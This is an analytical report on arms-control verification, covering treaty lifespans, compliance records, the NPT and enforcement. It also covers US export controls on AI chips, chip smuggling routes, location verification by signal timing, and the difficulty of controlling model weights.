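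Lippert's scores also allow a rough test of inspections alone. Eight of the agreements let the treaty body inspect on site, and their average success was 0.75. The other 11 averaged 0.55. However, the second group includes the INF and CFE treaties, which were inspected by the parties' own officers rather than a treaty body. Moving them to the first group changes the averages to 0.70 and 0.56. The agreements with inspections still average higher, but changing one or two scores could erase the difference.

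In a related analysis of 22 agreements, Lippert looked for combinations of features, as Budlong had. Caps on national forces failed or only partly succeeded when great-power rivals agreed to them without a strong treaty body or a demilitarised area. This group includes the INF and CFE treaties and two naval agreements from the 1930s. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk all had the same four features, but only Minsk failed. Lippert attributes the difference to the particulars of each case, such as how much Ukraine mattered to Russia.

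### Why strict inspections and short lives go together

Suppose inspections help every agreement survive, but rivals use them much more than other states do. The invented figures below show how many of 40 agreements survive for 30 years.

| | Strict inspections | Weak inspections or none |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements between rivals | 8 of 16 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Agreements between other states | 4 of 4 (100%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
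| All agreements | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

Inspections improve an agreement's odds of lasting, both between rivals and between other states. Yet across all 40 agreements, the inspected ones do worse, because most of them are between rivals, whose agreements fail more often. This is a selection problem, meaning that the agreements with inspections already differed from the others before inspections began.

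The real figures probably have this problem. Miars and colleagues found that agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal requires more monitoring when the temptation to cheat is greater, so the agreements that states are most tempted to break would have the strictest checks even if the checks worked perfectly.

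Some agreements also end because their negotiators set an end date. START I ran for its full 15-year term. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in full. So negotiators had fixed the lifespans of two of the four highest-scoring agreements before inspections began. The parties could still have replaced New START, as they had replaced START I, so its expiry does reflect poor relations. But a treaty that runs its full term has not failed the way the INF Treaty did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a limited term of 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

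The number of members also affects how long a treaty lasts. SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2019) divides its list into universal treaties, which any state can join, regional treaties and bilateral ones. In the table of twelve regimes, the five treaties open to all states are still in force, and the four between Washington and Moscow have ended. The number of members alone could explain much of this difference. If every member of every treaty had a 2 per cent chance of leaving each year, a treaty between two states would have about a 30 per cent chance of lasting 30 years (0.98 to the power of 60). A treaty with 190 members would still have about 100 after the same period. In practice, members leave the large treaties much less often than this.

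Other treaties last because they require little of their members. The Seabed Treaty bans fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor, but it allows missile submarines, which are more useful because they can move and hide. The United States had already given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union kept its own programme in secret. Neither country had to give up anything further to stay in the treaty.

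Effective verification can shorten an agreement's life, since a government that detects a violation may decide to leave. The United States left the INF Treaty after its intelligence services detected a Russian missile that the treaty banned. If they had missed it, the treaty might still be in force, with Russia still violating it.

None of these studies cover agreements that governments never concluded. Sánchez García and colleagues compared the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement with the share of its signatories that had not ratified it. They found no significant link, and if anything agreements with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications. Inspections therefore don't seem to deter signatories from ratifying. But a government that objects to inspections can keep them out of the text or refuse to sign, as the Soviet Union did over underground tests in 1963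 and the United States did over biological inspections in 2001.

Looking at the order of events within a single agreement avoids some of these problems, because the parties and the weapons stay the same. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty after a long quarrel over NATO's refusal to ratify a revised version. Iran ended the inspectors' extra access almost three years after the United States left the nuclear deal. In both cases the political break came first, then the inspections stopped, and the agreement ended years later. New START's inspections stopped because of the pandemic, two years before Russia invaded Ukraine, but Russia did not refuse to let them resume until after the invasion and the Western sanctions that followed.

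The INF Treaty is the exception, because its inspections ended on schedule while relations were still fairly good, more than a decade before the American accusations. It is the only one of the four in which the loss of inspectors could have encouraged the violation that ended the treaty, although the inspectors could visit only sites linked to the old missiles.

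## How often are the rules broken, and what happens after a violation is found?

In 2008, Russia began test flights of the missile that later brought down the INF Treaty. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. From 2010 to 2013, the State Department stated in each yearly compliance report that no INF issues had come up, according to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) by Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the subject. Anyone counting INF violations from those reports would have found none for about six years.

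### Who keeps the record

Undetected violations distort comparisons between treaties. Suppose ten violations occur under each of two treaties. Inspectors find eight under the first, while the second has no inspectors and outsiders learn of only two. The second treaty appears to be broken a quarter as often, and sending inspectors would at first make its record look worse.

Politics also affects which violations become public. Governments may keep quiet to protect their spies, or because they fear that news of one breach will encourage others. They also make accusations that nobody can settle. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island from an aircraft. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention held a formal meeting about it, but they had no inspectors to send and reached no firm conclusion.

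The fullest public record of compliance is the annual report required by American law, most recently the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). It covers compliance by the United States and by other countries. According to the U.S. State Department (2024), officials write it from facts that the intelligence agencies supply, and the Director of National Intelligence has to agree to the text. The public version leaves out classified evidence, so readers often cannot check a finding.

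The United States, which compiles this record, is also a party to the disputes. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's US compliance report "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted firmer judgements. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the 2020 edition accused others on little evidence. Russia makes its own accusations. In May 2021 its foreign ministry said that the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the New START limit, according to RBC's *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III* (2026). The two sides disagreed about whether weapons that the United States had converted still counted.

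International inspectorates are less partisan, but they report only on what their mandates let them check. A formal finding that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement also needs a decision by the governments on the IAEA's Board.

Academic datasets apply one definition to every country. Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* counts a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a violator only if it has a nuclear weapons programme. Sixteen states without a recognised right to nuclear weapons had a programme at some point between 1968 and 2010, and the nine that were NPT members at the time count as violators. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts seven. The two extra cases in Kaplow's count appear to be Romania and Taiwan. Weapons programmes are secret, so researchers often have to guess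 when one began.

Nine violators among nearly 190 members is about 5 per cent. This helps explain why experts disagree about how common violations are. Revill and colleagues call them rare, whereas Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) write in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that treaties nobody has ever violated are rare. Both can be true because, if each of 190 members has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a treaty at some point, the chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of 190, or about one in 17,000.

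### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold states back?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the dispute over whether the treaty deserves credit for the lower number. Optimists argue that inspections make cheating riskier and that companies running nuclear power stations press their governments to comply. Pessimists think the treaty merely selects for states that had little interest in the bomb anyway.

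Simply comparing members with non-members cannot settle this, because states choose whether to join. In a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for that choice. They used each state's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then paired a member in a given year with a non-member that had been about equally likely to join. In the matched sample, the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, making it 83 per cent lower for members.

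Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe. A government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to hide that intention, so two states that look alike in the data may have different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far, but doubts that anyone can isolate the treaty's effect, because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

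Of the 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Few states have ever sought nuclear weapons, so classifying a handful of cases differently can change a study's conclusion.

### Do violations lead to more violations?

Many states will give up a weapon only if others do the same. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 1962 on what terms they would renounce nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied wanted their neighbours to renounce them too. Kaplow reasoned that such states would watch how well others complied with the NPT and adjust their own behaviour.

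To test this, Kaplow calculated, for each year, the change in the number of members with a weapons programme over the previous three years. When that change was higher by one, a member's odds of having a programme were about twice as high. The odds were still 1.9 to 2.1 times as high after Kaplow controlled for factors such as recent wars, rivals with nuclear programmes and alliances with nuclear powers.

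The effect depended on inspections. In a further version of the model, one additional violator multiplies a member's odds of having a programme by

e^(−0.978 + 6.217V)

where V is the share of members whose safeguards agreements give inspectors regular access. If V is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8, and if V is 0.35, by about 3.3. When fewer than a quarter of members allowed such access, the effect was not statistically significant. Kaplow's explanation is that a clean record reassures nobody if inspectors had little chance of finding a violation. Stronger inspections make good news more convincing, but bad news too. Overall, members were less likely to have weapons programmes when more of them accepted inspections.

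Japan's history fits the theory. Secret commissions studied the possibility of a Japanese bomb into the early 1970s, when many doubted that the treaty would work. Japanese officials also warned Washington that further nuclear tests by India or others might push Japan to build a bomb. A defence study of 1994 and 1995 concluded that Japan should not build nuclear weapons, partly because doing so might wreck the treaty.

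The statistics, however, are based on very few violators. If the count of violators includes the state whose behaviour the model predicts, each new programme raises the trend used to predict it. Outside events could also change many states' behaviour at the same time. No country began a weapons programme in the 1990s and 51 joined the treaty, but the end of the Cold War may explain both.

### Have the strongest checks ever failed?

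Baker reviewed the record of verification in three kinds of nuclear agreement. In each, Baker concluded, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure:

- For non-proliferation, it is IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol.
- For limits on American and Russian weapons, it is the combination of data exchange, inspections and satellites under the INF Treaty, START I and New START.
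- For test bans, it is the worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

Ordinary safeguards, a weaker form of verification that focused on declared plants, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. In each case the programme ended, or others discovered it, before the state had a weapon.

A record of no known failures is weaker evidence when there have been few attempts to cheat. Baker notes that the Additional Protocol is nearly untested, with Iran as the only known case of a state pursuing weapons under it. Nuclear test monitoring has a better record, having detected all six North Korean tests, but a network that missed 39 per cent of such tests would still have about a 5 per cent chance of detecting six in a row. North Korea also announced its tests, and a state trying to hide one would choose a smaller explosion.

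Events since Baker wrote have cast doubt on all three parts of the claim. Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant that Iran announced in June 2025, but this doesn't count as a failure of the Additional Protocol, which Iran had stopped applying in 2021. Similarly, we know of no violations that New START's inspectors missed after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, but they were no longer there to look for them. In both cases, the verification system stopped running when a government withdrew its consent, rather than failing to detect cheating.

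The test-ban network faced a more direct challenge in February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the signal. China denies the accusation. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event at magnitude 2.75 and thought it very unlikely to be anything but an explosion, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported. The test-ban organisation said it had found no event matching a nuclear test on that day, even in later analyses, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026).

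A common rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock helps to judge the claim:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

By this formula, an ordinary explosion of magnitude 2.75 would equal only about five tonnes of TNT. American officials say that China prepared for tests of hundreds of tonnes. A 200-tonne test should register at about magnitude 3.9, so a cavity would have had to weaken the signal by a factor of about 15. That is more than the factor of ten that a government panel thought likely during the Cold War test-ban debates, but far below Albert Latter's theoretical limit of 300. The claim is physically possible, but the public evidence does not settle it. If the United States is right, this is the network's first known major failure.

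### After detection, what?

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later served in Reagan's Defense Department, published an article called "After Detection—What?" Iklé argued that "detecting violations is not enough", because a state that suffers no consequences still profits from cheating. A state gains from a violation if

G > p × C

where G is the value of the violation, p the chance of detection and C the cost of the response. If G is 10 and C is 5, cheating pays even when detection is certain. If C is 20, a detection rate just above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. Better satellites and inspectors can raise p, but only governments can raise C.

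Scholars have proposed three models for responding to violations. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes developed the managerial model in the 1990s. They thought that most states intend to comply and that when they fail, it is because the rules are unclear or they lack money or skill, so they recommended consultation and help. In the transformational model, states begin with modest obligations that many can accept, and working together gradually changes what they want. George Downs and two colleagues examined this idea in 2000 and doubted that it worked. The punitive model relies on penalties that outweigh what a state gains from the violation.

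Governments have responded to violations with both help and punishment, depending largely on the size of the breach. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The IAEA's Board expressed concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. The United States, Russia and Libya all missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the treaty's other members asked them for schedules and progress reports. Iraq's large weapons programme led to sanctions and compulsory disarmament.

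Punishment also depends on who the violator is. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any Council penalty against themselves or their friends. The Soviet Union was never punished for its biological weapons, and Russia protected Syria from Council action over chemical attacks. *Enforcement*, a chapter of Kaplow's 2022 book *Signing Away the Bomb*, finds that violators were less likely to face costly punishment if they belonged to more of the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kaplow suggests that enforcing states treat membership as a sign of a violator's intentions, and so of whether punishment would work. South Korea fits this explanation, but it was also an American ally.

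### Punishing a state or leaving a treaty

| Breach | Kind of regime | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret weapons programmes | Preventive | Sanctions and compulsory disarmament | Programmes ended, but the United States invaded in 2003 |
| North Korea's plutonium | Preventive | Talks and aid, then sanctions after its 2006 test | It has nuclear weapons |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Preventive | Talks, then American suspension and withdrawal | INF Treaty ended |
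| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Regulatory | The United States refused to conclude START I or an agreement on defence and space until Moscow corrected the violation | Moscow dismantled it |
| Russian refusal of New START inspections | Regulatory | The United States withheld its own data | Treaty expired without inspections |

When a country violates a preventive regime with many members, the others usually stay in the treaty and act against the violator, because leaving would not help them. If Iran breaks the NPT, for example, Sweden gains nothing by leaving. Sanctions, however, require many governments to agree and to give up trade.

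In a regulatory agreement between two rivals, the main way each side can punish a violation is to stop complying too. This is quick, needs nobody's permission, and can hurt the violator, whose opponent is no longer bound by the limits. It also tends to destroy the agreement. The INF Treaty ended the same way, although it was a preventive regime, so the number of parties seems to matter more here than the kind of regime.

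A rival can also apply pressure by making a violation an obstacle to agreements the violator wants, as Washington did with the Krasnoyarsk radar and START I, among other agreements. Koch and colleagues studied this breach alongside those by Iraq, North Korea and interwar Germany. Only Krasnoyarsk ended in a peaceful return to compliance, and they think Moscow might have held out longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power. In the other cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. The threat of force was the most effective inducement, though at great cost in Iraq.

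Koch and colleagues acknowledge that all four of their cases began with a violation, so their study cannot show how many governments considered cheating and decided against it.

### Do democracies comply while their rivals cheat?

The strategist Colin Gray went further than Iklé and argued that arms control must fail where it matters most, because the hostility that makes states need limits also prevents them from agreeing on limits or complying with them. In his view, states that trust each other can agree on limits but don't need them.

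Building on Gray's work, Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States follows treaties to the letter, while authoritarian rivals ignore them when they become inconvenient. Democratic leaders have a motive to play violations down, since admitting one means telling voters that a treaty the leaders praised has made the country less safe. For example, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but took two more years to call a meeting of the commission that handled such complaints.

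Dodge's best example is older. Nazi Germany told Britain that its battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, when it actually displaced 41,700. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* displaced almost 50% more than its declared 10,000 tons. Ships of this size are hard to hide, but British officials, some of whom had helped to negotiate the naval agreement, kept finding innocent explanations. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control as it has usually practised it.

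Some evidence supports the claim about democracies. In Kaplow's study, each additional point on a 21-point democracy scale lowered a member's odds of having a nuclear weapons programme by about 42 per cent. But democracies have broken agreements too. Germany began violating the Versailles Treaty under the democratic Weimar Republic, which had signed it under duress, and the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years late.

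Authoritarian states sometimes comply with arms-control treaties. Ford, a critic of Moscow, found that Russia consistently complied with its strategic arms treaties, including START I and, up to 2020, New START, even while it violated the INF Treaty. He found that compliance improved when relations with Washington warmed and worsened when they cooled, which partly supports Gray. But Russia kept complying with New START for years after it annexed Crimea in 2014, so hostility alone does not explain which rules it broke. Russia plausibly kept complying because New START still served its interests by limiting American forces.

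Defenders of arms control also argue that sceptics should compare a treaty with a world without it, not with perfect compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) summarises their view that agreements make rivals more transparent and military planning easier. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed every missile it had declared, but Russia had deployed several battalions of a new missile that the treaty banned by the time the United States withdrew. Whether the treaty was a good bargain depends on what Moscow would have built without it, which nobody can observe.

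Dodge wants Congress to demand, before it approves a treaty, a list of the likeliest violations and a concrete response to each. Koch and colleagues recommend much the same, though they admit that governments dislike planning publicly for a partner's cheating. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came close to this by including a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that could not be vetoed. European governments used it in 2025 and the sanctions returned within weeks, but inspectors have still not got back into the bombed enrichment plants.

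## How well can controls on AI chips be checked?

The IAEA has for decades counted 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb, while the United States has changed its rules on which AI chips China may buy almost every year since it introduced them in October 2022. Developers train large AI models on thousands of these chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. American officials hope that limiting the supply will slow China's progress in AI, especially for military purposes. The controls are preventive, but they are not based on a treaty, and China has never agreed to any checks.

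### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded set limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower data exchange. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the limits to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new ones. The H20 was weaker at training, but *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, rated it 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at inference, which means running a model after training. By then developers were also using inference to improve their models, so limits designed around training missed some of the chip performance that mattered for improving models.

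| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits on chips |
| December 2024 | Added controls on fast memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20 to China, then allowed them again three months later |
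| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule |

The H200 licences capped Nvidia's shipments to China at half the number of chips it shipped to American customers, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips bound for China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips out of about 3.4 million requested.

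A senior US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then Beijing was also limiting imports. In August it began licensing them case by case, and it required Chinese companies to keep outside the mainland most of the chips that the US allowed them to buy, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

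Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Financial Express also relays a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If Nvidia had sold all of these that quarter, each would have cost only about $4,000, far below the price of an H200. Either the $2.4 billion leaves out most of the sales or the number in Hong Kong is too high.

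Congress may soon make the rules stricter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools by Dutch and Japanese companies. None of the three was law as of 5 December 2026.

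### How chips reach China anyway

A smuggler usually starts with a company in a country where the sale needs no licence or a licence is easy to get. The company may be little more than a registered address. It orders servers, names itself or a local data centre as the end user, and resells the machines after delivery. Each resale adds another party between the manufacturer and the real buyer, and freight forwarders then move the servers through other countries.

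Smugglers also ship chips directly from the United States under false descriptions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's. Vietnam Star reports that the chips in the department's smuggling cases were worth more than $160 million. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about where the machines would end up.

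CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips "indisputable" but its exact volume unknown. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Customs records do not count smuggled chips, so estimates like this rest on indirect evidence, such as press reports about individual dealers. At about $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips, or about 4 per cent of the median estimate. The two figures do not cover exactly the same period, but prosecutors have probably reached only a small part of the trade.

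US authorities hid tracking devices in server shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). Like the Bureau's end-use checks, the trackers covered only suspicious shipments, so they could not show the overall smuggling rate.

Trade figures are not conclusive either. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, but much of that demand came from data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that appeared to be legal until November 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba, for instance, wanted more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Bureau refused.

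Chinese companies can also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

### Rented chips

The Bureau's rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. It requires a licence to send such chips to any foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with American headquarters.

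The Bureau measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The licence requirement begins above 12 million TPP, which 758 H100s just exceed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the figure at 223 chips for Nvidia's newer B300.

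At the limit, H100s running continuously would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training computation that the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the most powerful models. A company could try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten data centres. The Bureau counts data centres together if they are linked to share work, but a chip seller may not know that they are linked.

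Chip sellers have to do most of the checking. A seller must collect evidence that the data centre screens its customers and their owners. If the data centre does not provide it, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation. This gives honest sellers a strong reason to ask, but a data centre can still submit false records. The rule also does not cover chips in the United States, so a Chinese company may rent those.

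Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously told companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for a law extending its powers. The Bureau now also argues that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals.

### Screening, registers and inspections

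Screening takes place before a sale. Software can search company filings for hidden Chinese owners, and an exporter can ask whether the declared use fits the buyer's business. An order for 2,000 GPUs from a firm that sold furniture last year, for example, should prompt questions. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends such checks but notes that they cannot monitor a chip after delivery.

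A register would record where every chip is supposed to be, so that an inspector who finds one in Kuala Lumpur could tell whether it belongs there. The New START database recorded the same for missiles. Missiles stayed with their owners, but a chip may pass through a distributor, a server maker and several data centres. CSET therefore recommends that a single body keep the register and update it whenever a chip changes hands.

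Inspectors can use the register to draw a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 500. If inspectors check 60 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. Inspectors must verify each chip's identity electronically, because a server's case may be empty or hold a cheaper chip.

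The operator should also have little time to prepare. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticises a draft of that bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, which would let an operator borrow chips or move them before the visit. New START dealt with this by requiring the inspected country to stop moving missiles at a base within an hour of inspectors naming it. Commercial data centres have no comparable rule.

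On-site visits are expensive, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk sales. An auditor could instead direct a video tour, telling an employee which rack to open and which serial number to film. Video is cheaper, but the company can stage it, and AI can now generate convincing footage.

### Timing a signal

Satellite navigation is an unreliable way to locate a chip because its signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, and a smuggler can fake them. The alternative is to estimate the chip's distance by timing a message sent to it and back.

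1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

Light travels at about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. The signal makes the journey twice, so the greatest possible distance to the chip, in kilometres, is

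d = 200 × t ÷ 2

where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,000 km. Somebody using a radio link could send the signal at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would allow for 1,500 km.

The reply time gives a circle around the landmark, and the chip may be anywhere inside it. Detours and waits at routers increase the estimated distance, and if the chip needs a millisecond to sign its reply, that adds another 100 km. A checker can narrow the area by repeating the test and using the fastest reply, or by combining circles from several landmarks. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

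This makes the method good at confirming that a chip has not left a region far from China. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre. If a chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it is not in Hainan. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that answers a landmark there in 2 milliseconds could still be in China. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a reply within about 0.3 milliseconds.

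A chip that does not answer may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in a warehouse. An investigator can use the missing answer to decide which buyer to visit, but not to locate the chip. The test also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its key and put it in a computer near the landmark, which would then answer for a chip that was already in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. The method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. Finally, a correct location does not show who is using the chip, so a data centre in Malaysia could pass every test while renting its computers to a Chinese company.

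CSET concludes that the most practical combination is signal timing with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. This would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. CSET also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

### Which checks are in force

Buyer screening and the Bureau's end-use checks are already in force, but no American law yet requires location checks. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, though the department could choose audits or company declarations instead of signal timing. The bill does not require a kill switch to disable chips remotely, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

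Chipmakers seem to have given different answers in public and in private about whether chips can be tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

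On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it has not given a date. An earlier version estimated a chip's location from signal delays and cryptographic proof of its identity, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is about a ninth of the number of chips the Bureau had approved for China alone by May. Nvidia also profits from the sales it would be checking. To avoid such a conflict of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by the Bureau run the landmark servers.

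### Models are harder to control than chips

Inspectors can discover that a chip is missing by counting, but they cannot detect the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in the same way, because copying the file leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

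The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, since anyone can already download them. The government never enforced the requirement, and the November rule removed it.

General export law covers some AI software but is poorly suited to it. SIPRI explains that software or technology usually falls under the controls only if it was specially designed for a listed item or is required for one. Most AI models serve too many purposes to meet this test. To prove an illegal transfer, investigators have to look for traces in the company's computers.

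A foreign user may not need a model's weights to get export-controlled information from it. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers about weapons on the US munitions list. Every model produced material that would probably need an export licence in at least one category, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The researchers asked ordinary questions and did not try to defeat the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

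Just Security argues that the developer is probably the exporter in such cases. But an expert can take hours to decide whether one answer needs a licence, and the decision depends on the user's nationality and location, which the user can falsify. Blocking every doubtful answer would make the model useless for much ordinary engineering.

### How long can the controls last?

The United States has no joint arrangement like CoCom for AI chips. It applies many of its chip rules abroad because foreign factories use American technology. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies before imposing controls on their companies. The Dutch toolmaker ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist such controls. The November rule threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. This may secure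 their cooperation, but their officials will have little reason to look for smugglers once the pressure eases.

Commercial pressure has already changed American policy. Nvidia's lobbying helped remove an earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months arguing for the H200 sales that President Trump allowed that December. Opponents of stricter rules can point to 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts. A former congressman who voted for the satellite rules predicts in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that chip controls will have the same effect.

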